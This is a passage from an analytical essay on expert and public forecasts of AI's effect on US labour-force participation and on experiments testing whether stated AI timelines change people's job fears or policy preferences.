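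Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student but rarely solves a hard problem itself. In the moderate scenario, it drafts novels that a publisher would release after ordinary editing, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI agents run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots fix the plumbing while doing the dishes. A skill counts as achieved only if AI can do the work about as reliably as a professional and for no more than the professional's pay.

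LEAP had asked about shares of votes. Karger's team instead asked for the probability that a panel of experts in 2030 would choose each scenario more often than the other two, so the answers can be used in a calculation. The table shows each group's average.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
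| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The groups' forecasts barely differ, but individual forecasts within each group vary widely. The middle half of the economists gave the slow scenario a 17% to 60% chance and the rapid one a 7% to 20% chance. The public gave the rapid scenario a higher chance than any other group did, although LEAP's public expects slower progress than experts do on most measurable questions. The public also split its forecasts most evenly among the three scenarios, as people tend to do when they are unsure.

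All respondents had just read the preliminary results from LEAP, whose experts expected 30% of votes to go to the slow scenario, 48% to the moderate one and 22% to the rapid one. The economists' 47% for the moderate scenario is very close to LEAP's 48%, but their figure for the rapid scenario is eight points lower, so they did not simply copy the LEAP results.

### What they expect for the labour force

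The main measure of employment was the labour-force participation rate, which stood at 62.6% in January 2025. Unlike the unemployment rate, it reflects people who have given up looking for work. Respondents forecast the rate for 2030 and 2050, first overall and then assuming each scenario. The table shows each group's median forecast.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if slow | 2050, if moderate | 2050, if rapid |
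|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.3% | 60.0% | 59.7% | 59.7% | 59.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 59.1% | 58.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 62.0% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 58.0% |

All four groups expect participation to fall, and to fall further if AI progresses rapidly. But most of the fall doesn't depend on rapid progress. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, expects participation of about 62.2% in 2050, almost four points above the economists' overall forecast. The gap is still three points when the economists assume slow progress.

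The economists expected unemployment to stay near 5% in both years, or 6% in the rapid scenario. Dario Amodei has suggested that AI could push it to between 10% and 20% within five years. Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist saw only about a 10% chance of unemployment reaching 10% by 2030.

The survey's most quoted figure will probably be the 10 million jobs that would be lost to AI by 2050 in the rapid scenario. Karger's team started from a labor force participation rate of 62% in February 2026, which would fall to 55.0% in the rapid scenario and 59.2% in the slow one. They attributed the 4.2-point difference to AI. That is about 11 million of the roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, which the team rounded down to 10 million.

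The 10 million are people who have left the labour force, not jobs that have disappeared. The figure includes people who retire early because AI has made them rich, but excludes people who lose a job and keep looking for another. One economist wrote that AI might make Americans "so wealthy that people prefer leisure". The slow scenario also includes some AI, so it isn't a pure baseline. The economists gave the scenario behind the 10 million figure a 14% chance.

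The 10 million figure also depends heavily on the weights. Reweighting the economists' answers lowered their median for 2050 from 58.0% to 55.0% in the rapid scenario, and from 60.0% to 58.3% overall. The three-point drop in the rapid scenario is nearly as large as the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios. Karger and colleagues note that such shifts are small compared with the economists' own uncertainty, and give an 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for the rapid forecast. That makes the choice of weights less of a concern, but it is also a reason for caution in quoting 10 million.

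### From a belief about pace to a forecast of jobs

A person's overall forecast should be an average of their forecasts for the three scenarios, with each one weighted by how likely they think it is:

participation = P(slow) × L(slow) + P(moderate) × L(moderate) + P(rapid) × L(rapid)

Here P is the probability of a scenario and L is the participation rate expected in it. For the economists in 2050, this gives

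0.386 × 59.2 + 0.474 × 57.0 + 0.140 × 55.0 = 57.6

When asked directly, the economists said 58.3%. The two figures are close enough to use, though they needn't match exactly, because the probabilities are group averages and the participation rates are medians, so the six numbers don't come from any single economist's forecast.

Suppose an economist, Kai, shares the group's views on what each scenario would do to the labour force but gives rapid progress a 70% chance, moderate 20% and slow 10%. Kai's forecast would be 55.8%, which is 1.8 points, or just under 5 million people, below the group's. Someone certain of the slow scenario would forecast 59.2%, and someone certain of the rapid one 55.0%. If people agree on the forecast for each scenario, disagreement about pace can therefore change the overall forecast by at most 4.2 points.

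Economists disagree about employment even when they are told to assume the same pace of AI progress. In the rapid scenario, the middle half of their forecasts for labor force participation in 2050 runs from 50% to 60%. Karger's team also split the economists by whether they thought rapid AI would lift economic growth to at least 5% a year by 2030. In the same scenario, the median participation forecast for 2050 was 46.6% among the 15 who expected that much growth and 58.0% among the 44 who expected less.

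The next table redoes the calculation with these two figures in place of the economists' 55.0%. It keeps the whole group's forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios, so it is only a rough guide to what either camp would forecast.

| Participation assumed in the rapid scenario | With the economists' probabilities | With Kai's probabilities | Effect of Kai's faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.6% (high-growth economists) | 56.4% | 49.9% | −6.5 points |
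| 55.0% (all economists) | 57.6% | 55.8% | −1.8 points |
| 58.0% (other economists) | 58.0% | 57.9% | −0.1 points |

People's expectations about the pace of AI progress strongly affect their employment forecasts only if they think rapid progress would eliminate most jobs. Two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive could therefore have different employment forecasts mainly because they disagree about how AI would affect jobs.

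The economists' answers suggest that disagreement about timing explains little of their disagreement about employment. The 25 who gave rapid progress a higher chance than the median economist did had a median overall forecast of 60.0% labour force participation in 2050, slightly above the 58.0% of the other 35. For 2030 their forecast was slightly lower, at 60.4% against 61.4%. The two groups' answers overlap so much in both years that neither difference means much. The high-growth economists, who differ from the rest over what rapid AI would do, gave an overall forecast of 53.3% for 2050, against 60.0%.

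LEAP found a similar pattern when it gave its own panel a shorter version of the same survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice as high as in Karger's sample. Yet economists in both samples forecast 55.0% participation for 2050 in that scenario, and LEAP's economists gave a higher overall forecast, 60.0% against 58.3%. This is weak evidence because different people answered at slightly different times, but it gives no sign that doubling the chance of rapid progress lowers the employment forecast.

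The calculation can also explain the gap between the economists and the public. With the public's own numbers, it gives labour force participation of 59.6% in 2050, two points above the economists' figure. Replacing only the public's probabilities with the economists' changes the result to 59.7%, so different views on the pace of AI progress account for almost none of the gap. The public forecasts higher participation because it expects AI to change participation less, and because it expects more people in the labour force even if AI progresses slowly.

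### Splitting up the disagreement

Karger's team reached the same conclusion more formally. They measured the spread of the economists' beliefs about an outcome using the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), then asked how much of it came from each of four sources.

To do this, they fitted two probability curves to each economist's low, middle and high estimates, one for the overall estimates and one for the rapid scenario. From these curves and the economist's probability of rapid progress, they calculated a curve for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. They then pooled the curves across economists. The table shows the results for participation.

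| Source of the spread | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about participation in a given scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about participation in a given scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.2% | 0.2% |

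Most of the spread in forecasts comes from people being unsure, rather than from disagreement between them. Nearly all the disagreement is about what would happen in a given scenario. For 2050, this disagreement is about 200 times as large as disagreement about the pace of AI progress. The team found the same pattern for growth, unemployment, household income and wealth inequality, and among AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

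The method can detect disagreement about the pace of AI progress. Karger's team illustrates this with two hypothetical forecasters of economic growth. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% a year if it happens and 2% if not. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if not. They differ mainly over how likely rapid progress is, and the method attributes 11% of the variance to that and only 3% to their growth forecasts for each scenario.

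The economists' figure is tiny because it depends on a product:

disagreement about pace = (gap between scenarios)² × (variance of people's chances of rapid progress)

The published shares imply that the economists' average forecast for 2050 was about 3.7 points lower in the rapid scenario than in the other two combined. The probabilities they gave to rapid progress typically varied by about 8 percentage points. Multiplying these figures and squaring the result shows that disagreement about pace contributed about 0.09 squared points, out of a total variance of 45. If half of the economists had been certain of rapid progress and the other half certain of something slower, with the same gap between scenarios, disagreement about pace would have contributed between 3 and 4 squared points, compared with 18 from disagreement about what happens in a given scenario. The result for this group therefore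 doesn't depend on the economists having similar views on pace.

### The case that it is about the AI after all

Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects fourteen published forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth, ranging from 0.07 to about 30 percentage points. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between such forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. Karger's team quotes Cunningham's explanation: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On his account, forecasters differ mainly over how capable AI will become, and much less over how fast firms will adopt it or how well it can replace human work.

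Two of the forecasts on his list show why he might think so. The economist Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years, and gets the 0.07 points. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume in their baseline that machines will be able to do every task within twenty years, and get growth of about 18% a year. Each side might accept much of the other's economics and still reject the result. But Acemoglu's 4.6% depends partly on an economic assumption, because he takes 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and then assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate only 23% of those.

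Published models and a survey panel can also give different answers because they reflect the views of different people. Some published forecasts assume full automation and others assume almost none, while most of the economists Karger's team surveyed put the chance of rapid progress between 7% and 20%. The team accepts that its sample may miss the people with the most extreme beliefs about AI, so its result may not apply to a disagreement between Acemoglu and the head of an AI company.

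The most serious weakness in the survey's result, even for its own panel, is that the scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030, while the forecasts run to 2050. An economist who expects slow progress until 2030, but machines that can do every task by 2042, the date that conference authors now give, might forecast very low participation for 2050 in all three scenarios. The method would record this as an unusual view of AI's effects, although it is a view about timing. The 39.7% for disagreement about effects in 2050 therefore includes any disagreement about when human-level AI arrives after 2030. The 2030 figure does not have this problem. Disagreement about what happens in a scenario is smaller for that year, at 11.6%, but still far larger than disagreement about pace.

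The claim in the paper's abstract that experts disagree about "the economic effects of highly capable AI systems" is also too strong. About four-fifths of the 39.7% comes from the slow and moderate scenarios combined. The published shares imply that economists' forecasts for 2050 typically varied from their average by about 5 points if they assumed rapid progress and about 4 points if they assumed anything slower. Some of that variation must come from disagreement about ageing, immigration and when people retire, which would produce different forecasts of the 2050 labour force even if AI stopped improving now. The economists mentioned all three factors when explaining their forecasts.

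Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides the economists' widest disagreement about pace, which is over how likely the slow scenario is. Including that disagreement would change little, because their medians for the two scenarios are only 2.2 points apart. By the same formula, it would add about half a squared point to the contribution from pace, compared with 18 from effects.

Karger and colleagues point out that two people can read "rapid" differently: one may imagine AI that only just meets the description, and the other AI far beyond it. If the second person forecasts lower participation, the method counts a difference in the AI they imagined as a difference in their economic views. The team thinks this had little effect, because the written explanations showed a fairly consistent pattern. Respondents who departed from the scenario mostly assumed that AI would improve faster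 at office work than at physical work.

### Did they take the scenario literally?

Cunningham (2026) raises a different doubt in *Taking AGI Literally*. He writes that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking himself what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can do. When he did, he concluded that "things would go bananas". An economist with ten scenario-based questions still to answer may not take the idea literally either.

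The economists' forecasts for types of work give this some support. In the rapid scenario, robots can cook, clean and fix pipes in any home faster than most people, and AI outperforms every customer-service agent. Yet the median economist expected care and service occupations to grow from about 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050, more than the 52.5% they expected overall. This category includes shops, transport, hospitals, private schools and restaurants. They expected industrial and trade work to shrink from about 13% to 8%, and office work to hold steady at about a fifth.

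The economists might have good reasons for this. Respondents knew that the scenarios described what AI could do, not what firms would use, and many customers may want a human nurse or waiter no matter what a robot can do. Some economists argued that electricity and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity. Others expected the shortage of chips and power plants to slow adoption. These arguments apply even if one takes the scenario literally. But we can't tell from the forecasts whether an economist pictured widely available robots that customers refuse, or AI less capable than the scenario described.

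In the rapid scenario, only the public expected care and service work to shrink. It forecast a fall to 42% of the labour force, while AI experts forecast a rise to about 50%. On this question, at least, the public's answer seems more consistent with the robots the scenario describes.

Karger's team also asked each respondent to rank ten of 43 occupational groups by how much employment would grow or shrink between 2025 and 2030. Economists most often expected growth for personal service workers, personal care workers, health professionals and the armed forces. They most often expected losses for keyboard clerks, other clerical workers, machine operators and assemblers.

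The ranking hardly changed when the economists assumed rapid AI progress. For most groups, somewhat fewer economists expected growth, but none of the differences was clear enough to rule out chance. Each of the 69 economists rated ten groups, so only about 16 rated any one group, and the survey could have missed a real difference. The economists' expectations also had no visible relationship with a widely used measure of how exposed each occupation's tasks are to language models. Forecasters seem to expect these occupations, like those Frey and Osborne scored, to grow or shrink for many reasons, and AI's speed is only one of them.

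### Mild forecasts and strong fears

In the surveys of 2025 and 2026, early dates for human-level AI no longer reliably go with long lists of jobs at risk, though the pattern is complicated. The two did go together among Walsh's readers, which suggested that one belief caused the other.

The public's forecasts are the most optimistic about jobs of any group in Karger's survey, with the highest participation for 2050 and the lowest unemployment for 2030, at 4.3% against the economists' 5.0%. These answers need some caution because many members of the public gave inconsistent forecasts. For participation in 2050, the team had to drop 42% of the public from the variance analysis, compared with 8% of the economists. Respondents also saw a chart of past values before they answered, which the team suspects pulled forecasts towards the historical trend.

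People are far less calm when asked about their own jobs. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that American workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average, or nearly 11% a year. In a 2024 New York Federal Reserve survey, workers put their chance of losing a job for *any* reason within a year at 13% on average.

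Workers' estimates vary widely around the average. Among those who did not use AI on the job, 53% put the risk below 5%, while 10% of those who did use it put the risk above 50%. A minority of very worried people therefore raises the average substantially.

So far, job market data do not justify these fears. Hartley's team compared occupations more and less exposed to AI and found no statistically significant effect on job postings or on the rate at which people lost or left work. Evidence on young workers is more mixed. Karger and colleagues cite an American study in which employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to other workers, and a Danish study that found a similar fall but could not link it to the firms that had adopted AI.

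A worker can fear for their own job and still expect labour force participation to stay near 62%. Hartley's team reports that about 16% of American workers lose a job in a normal year, and participation has stayed fairly steady because most people who lose a job look for another. People can therefore expect AI to cause more job losses, including their own, without expecting the labour force to shrink.

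Workers' fear of losing their jobs seems to come from experience with AI rather than from when they expect human-level AI to arrive. Workers who used AI on the job put their risk at 25%, against 18% for those who did not. Among users in the same broad occupation and demographic group, an extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a perceived risk 3.2 percentage points higher. Workers who feared for their jobs more than the typical user were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics or equipment maintenance, while the less fearful were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley's team thinks people learn what AI can replace by watching it do the central part of their work. The causation could also run the other way, since workers worried about being replaced may spend more time learning to use AI.

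The public is also pessimistic about AI in general. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026), 40% of American adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, and 16% expected a positive one. They were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic about society, with 48% expecting a negative effect and 14% a positive one. Respondents may have been thinking about things other than jobs.

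Economists and the public in Karger's survey differ most over policy. Among the public, 57% supported a federal job guarantee, which would offer work at $15 an hour or more to any adult who wanted it, compared with 14% of economists. A universal basic income of $1,000 a month had the support of 48% of the public and 37% of economists. The public was more supportive of both programmes despite its milder forecasts for employment.

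The economists' policy preferences did not follow their forecasts either. Of the six policies in the survey, they expected the job guarantee to raise participation the most, by two points in 2030 if AI progressed rapidly, but fewer of them supported it than any other policy.

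## Does hearing a different date change what people expect or want for jobs?

Walsh concluded from the gap he measured that the public's expectations might need dampening, because society might have more time to prepare for automation than people feared. He still wanted machines to help people rather than replace them wherever possible, and warned that taxi and truck drivers would need new skills once driverless vehicles were common.

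That advice depends on the experts' date being right, and conference authors have since moved their date almost two decades earlier. On some questions, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's one about eight-hour software tasks, the public now expects slower progress than experts do, so telling people the experts' view would lead them to expect faster progress.

The advice also assumes that people who hear a later date will believe it and then feel differently about jobs. Researchers have tested this by giving people different dates, or different claims about AI and work, and then asking for their views.

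### Reading 2026, 2030 or 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most direct test in March 2024. They randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth group got no timeline. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how much they worried about losing work, and rated policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

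Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these policies, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's article in *The Journal of Politics*, which Menon's university published in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025). Taken together, people who read any of the three texts were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences did not change.

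UC Merced's longer account, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that readers expected automation somewhat sooner, and that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss.

This is awkward for Walsh, because the 2060 text comes close to following his advice. It gave people the date from the 2022 survey of conference authors, and they worried more than people who got no date. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, they worried about losing a job within the next decade, which ends about 26 years before the AI in the text was due, so the date should have reassured them. They may have noticed mainly that experts expected machines to replace teachers and nurses, and paid little attention to the year.

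Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more believable than a claim that AI would upend work within two years. People who doubted the 2026 text were right, because the year is nearly over and machines have not replaced workers across those professions. But the experiment did not test whether belief in the forecasts affected the results. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 poll, the median American expected AGI within two years, so the 2026 text may instead have given many readers little reason to react because it told them what they already thought.

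The 2060 result could also be due to chance. The experiment compared three dates with the control group, so even if none of the texts had any effect, at least one difference would appear "significant" up to one time in seven. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, which gives a margin of error of about 0.11 standard deviations for the difference between any two. The experiment could therefore have missed a small effect of a nearer date, but a large effect is unlikely, even with dates up to 34 years apart.

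### Why a nearer date should have mattered

Menon and Zhang had expected shorter timelines to cause more alarm and more demand for government help. They drew on construal level theory. The standard account of it is *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*, by the psychologists Trope and Liberman (2010). According to the theory, people think about distant things in abstract terms and about near things in concrete ones. Things can be distant in time or space, but also socially, as a stranger is compared with a friend, or because they are unlikely.

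Suppose a bookkeeper hears that software will replace bookkeepers in two years. She will probably think about her rent, her age and which firms nearby are hiring. If she hears that it will happen in 36 years, she is more likely to think about the future of office work in general. The two-year forecast should worry her more, because it brings concrete problems to mind, and should make her want a retraining scheme more.

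The argument is that a nearer date makes people think more concretely, and that concrete thinking makes them more worried. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested the first part with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Of these, 2,941 took part in a repeat of a 1998 experiment on distance in time. The experiment measured whether people preferred to describe an action by its purpose or by how it is done. For instance, locking a door can be described as making the house safe or as turning a key.

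Thinking about the distant future moved people towards purposes by 0.92 standard deviations in the original study and by 0.08 in the new one. If answers follow a bell curve, someone thinking about the distant future would give a more abstract answer than someone thinking about the near future about 74% of the time in the original study and 52% in the new one. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

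Calderon and colleagues did not test whether abstract thinking changes worries or behaviour. But if distance in time barely changes how abstractly people think, it can hardly change their worries through abstract thinking. Their results, which came out after Menon and Zhang's article, make the lack of an effect in that article look much less surprising.

### Ten, twenty or fifty years of job losses

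Zhang had already found, in a 2018 survey with Dafoe, that the time frame made little difference. The survey adapted a question that the US National Science Foundation asked Americans eight times between 1983 and 2003, about whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. Zhang and Dafoe changed the subject to "automation and AI" and randomly varied the period. A quarter of the sample got no time frame, and the others were asked about the next 10, 20 or 50 years. *Trend across time*, a chapter of the report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the experiment, and GovAI's *Appendix C* gives the results. In the table, negative numbers mean that people on average disagreed that automation would create more jobs than it eliminated.

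| Time frame in the question | Average answer | No answer or "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.52 | 25% |
| 10 years | −0.67 | 25% |
| 20 years | −0.64 | 26% |
| 50 years | −0.58 | 24% |

People were slightly less pessimistic about longer periods, but differences this large would appear by chance about 22% of the time. Zhang and Dafoe called the result puzzling because anyone who expects machines to take over more and more tasks should expect more job losses over 50 years than over 10. They suggested that people might expect the next decade to be disruptive and later ones to be calmer once institutions have adapted. That explanation fits the public's belief that HLMI was about as likely as not to arrive by 2028.

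Another possibility is that people answered from a general feeling about automation without adjusting for the number of years. The older surveys give this some support. A similar share of Americans disagreed in 2018 as in the earlier surveys, although the machines in question had changed from factory robots to AI. But agreement had fallen by 12 points since 2003, and "don't know" had risen by 18, perhaps partly because the 2018 survey was online and the earlier ones were by telephone.

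This experiment tested whether people connect job losses with time when a question prompts them to, and most apparently don't. Unlike Menon and Zhang's experiment, it gave people no new information.

### A percentage in place of a date

People change their expectations about jobs when they hear an estimate of the share AI could replace. In *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) surveyed full-time employees in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. The employees worked in sales and administration, engineering, planning and specialist jobs, or creative work. Some read that a well-known study estimated that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs "in the future", and others read 47%. Neither version gave a date. Before and after reading the estimate, the employees predicted the share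 of jobs generative AI would replace within 1, 5 and 10 years.

The higher figure is Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate of jobs at risk, which predates generative AI. Aoki's team acknowledge that the original studies measured exposure, but they wrote "replaced" because they thought "exposed" would confuse people.

People moved their expectations only slightly towards the figure they read. Based on the published estimates, reading 47% instead of 14% raised the share of jobs that respondents expected AI to replace within ten years by about 2.3 percentage points in the United States and 3.6 in Japan. The effect on one-year expectations was about one point or less in both countries. Nearly half of the Americans and 59% of the Japanese did not change their ten-year estimate at all.

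Aoki's team consider two explanations for the larger shifts at ten years. People may be less sure about the distant future and so rely more on an expert's figure, or they may read "in the future" as "in the long run". If the second explanation is right, readers assumed a late date themselves.

Americans who came to expect more replacement also expected weaker demand for their own job within a year, especially if they had a degree. In Japan, people who came to expect more replacement became more willing to use generative AI at work. The size of these effects is doubtful because the text changed people's expectations of replacement so little. Among American graduates, each extra point of expected replacement went with a drop of more than eight points in the measure of demand for their job, which is hard to take literally. The researchers also compared only the groups that read the 47% and 14%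 figures, leaving out a third group that had read about astronomy, so the results don't show the effect of reading either figure compared with reading neither.

Reassuring information may also reduce people's fears about automation. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, found that most respondents in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter worried about their own prospects. Scientific findings about the likely effects on the labour market reduced these concerns, though reactions depended on prior beliefs. However, this information was about what automation does to jobs, whereas Walsh wanted to tell people how long it would take.

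### Speeches that changed what people wanted

None of these experiments changed support for policy, but a much larger one did. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in October and early November 2024. Some read an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced speech about automation and AI by an invented politician, and a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions. The table shows how many percentage points each speech added to or subtracted from these shares.

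| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Give job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The speeches contained no forecast date and no expert evidence. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, then promised policies to protect workers. People who had just read that promise were more likely to say that politicians should act. That is a smaller step than going from "AI will arrive in 2030" to "the government should pay for retraining". They also had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing, so they could not skim past it.

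Battiston and colleagues also asked a broader question than Menon and Zhang. Support for intervention in general rose or fell with the tone of the speech, but support for most specific policies did not. All three speeches, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. The exception was a tax on robots, which had clearly more support after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one. The two experiments therefore disagree less on most specific policies than their headline results suggest.

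The speeches did not change how likely people thought they were to lose their *own* job within five years. Their effects on policy views also seem to have been brief. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again around the turn of the year, they found no differences between the groups. Each group had about 750 people, so they could have missed a lasting difference of three or four points. An American election and the collapse of the German government had also drawn people's attention to other issues.

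### When the date makes a difference

In these experiments, people hardly responded to the year given in a message about AI and jobs. They responded a little to the number of jobs, and somewhat more to a judgment about whether the change is good and to a proposal for what to do about it.

Policy views also often have little to do with beliefs about jobs, as Karger and colleagues found. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) describes three earlier experiments by Zhang, in which making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia had British adults use generative AI. The participants came to like the technology more and did not see their own jobs as more at risk, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy.

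Some people's views on AI and jobs may come from their general outlook rather than from forecasts. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of workers' values and politics, cautions that people who are already pessimistic or politically alienated may be quicker to see AI as a threat to their job. Hearing a different date would do little to change that pessimism or alienation.

The forecast date should matter most to people whose decisions depend on it. If machines take over accounting in 2035 rather than 2060, a 60-year-old accountant who plans to retire in 2031 loses nothing, but a 19-year-old choosing whether to study accountancy loses most of a career. A survey average across adults of all ages could hide a strong reaction among the few in the 19-year-old's position.

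*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) tested whether information about automation affected employers, in this case German tax advisers. The information changed their plans for adopting AI but not their job advertising over the following five months. The estimated effect on the chance of posting a vacancy lay between a fall of 0.19 percentage points and a rise of 0.50. Five months may be too short to see a change in hiring, but the result is a reason not to assume that employers who revise their beliefs will also change their decisions.

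Seeing AI do their own work seems to affect people more than hearing a date. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and co-authors (2025) in which workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos changed support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. This fits the finding by Hartley's team that workers who use AI more are more afraid of losing their jobs to it. If Walsh told a worried bookkeeper today that most researchers expect HLMI in the 2040s, it would probably do little to calm her, because she may already have watched a chatbot reconcile her accounts.
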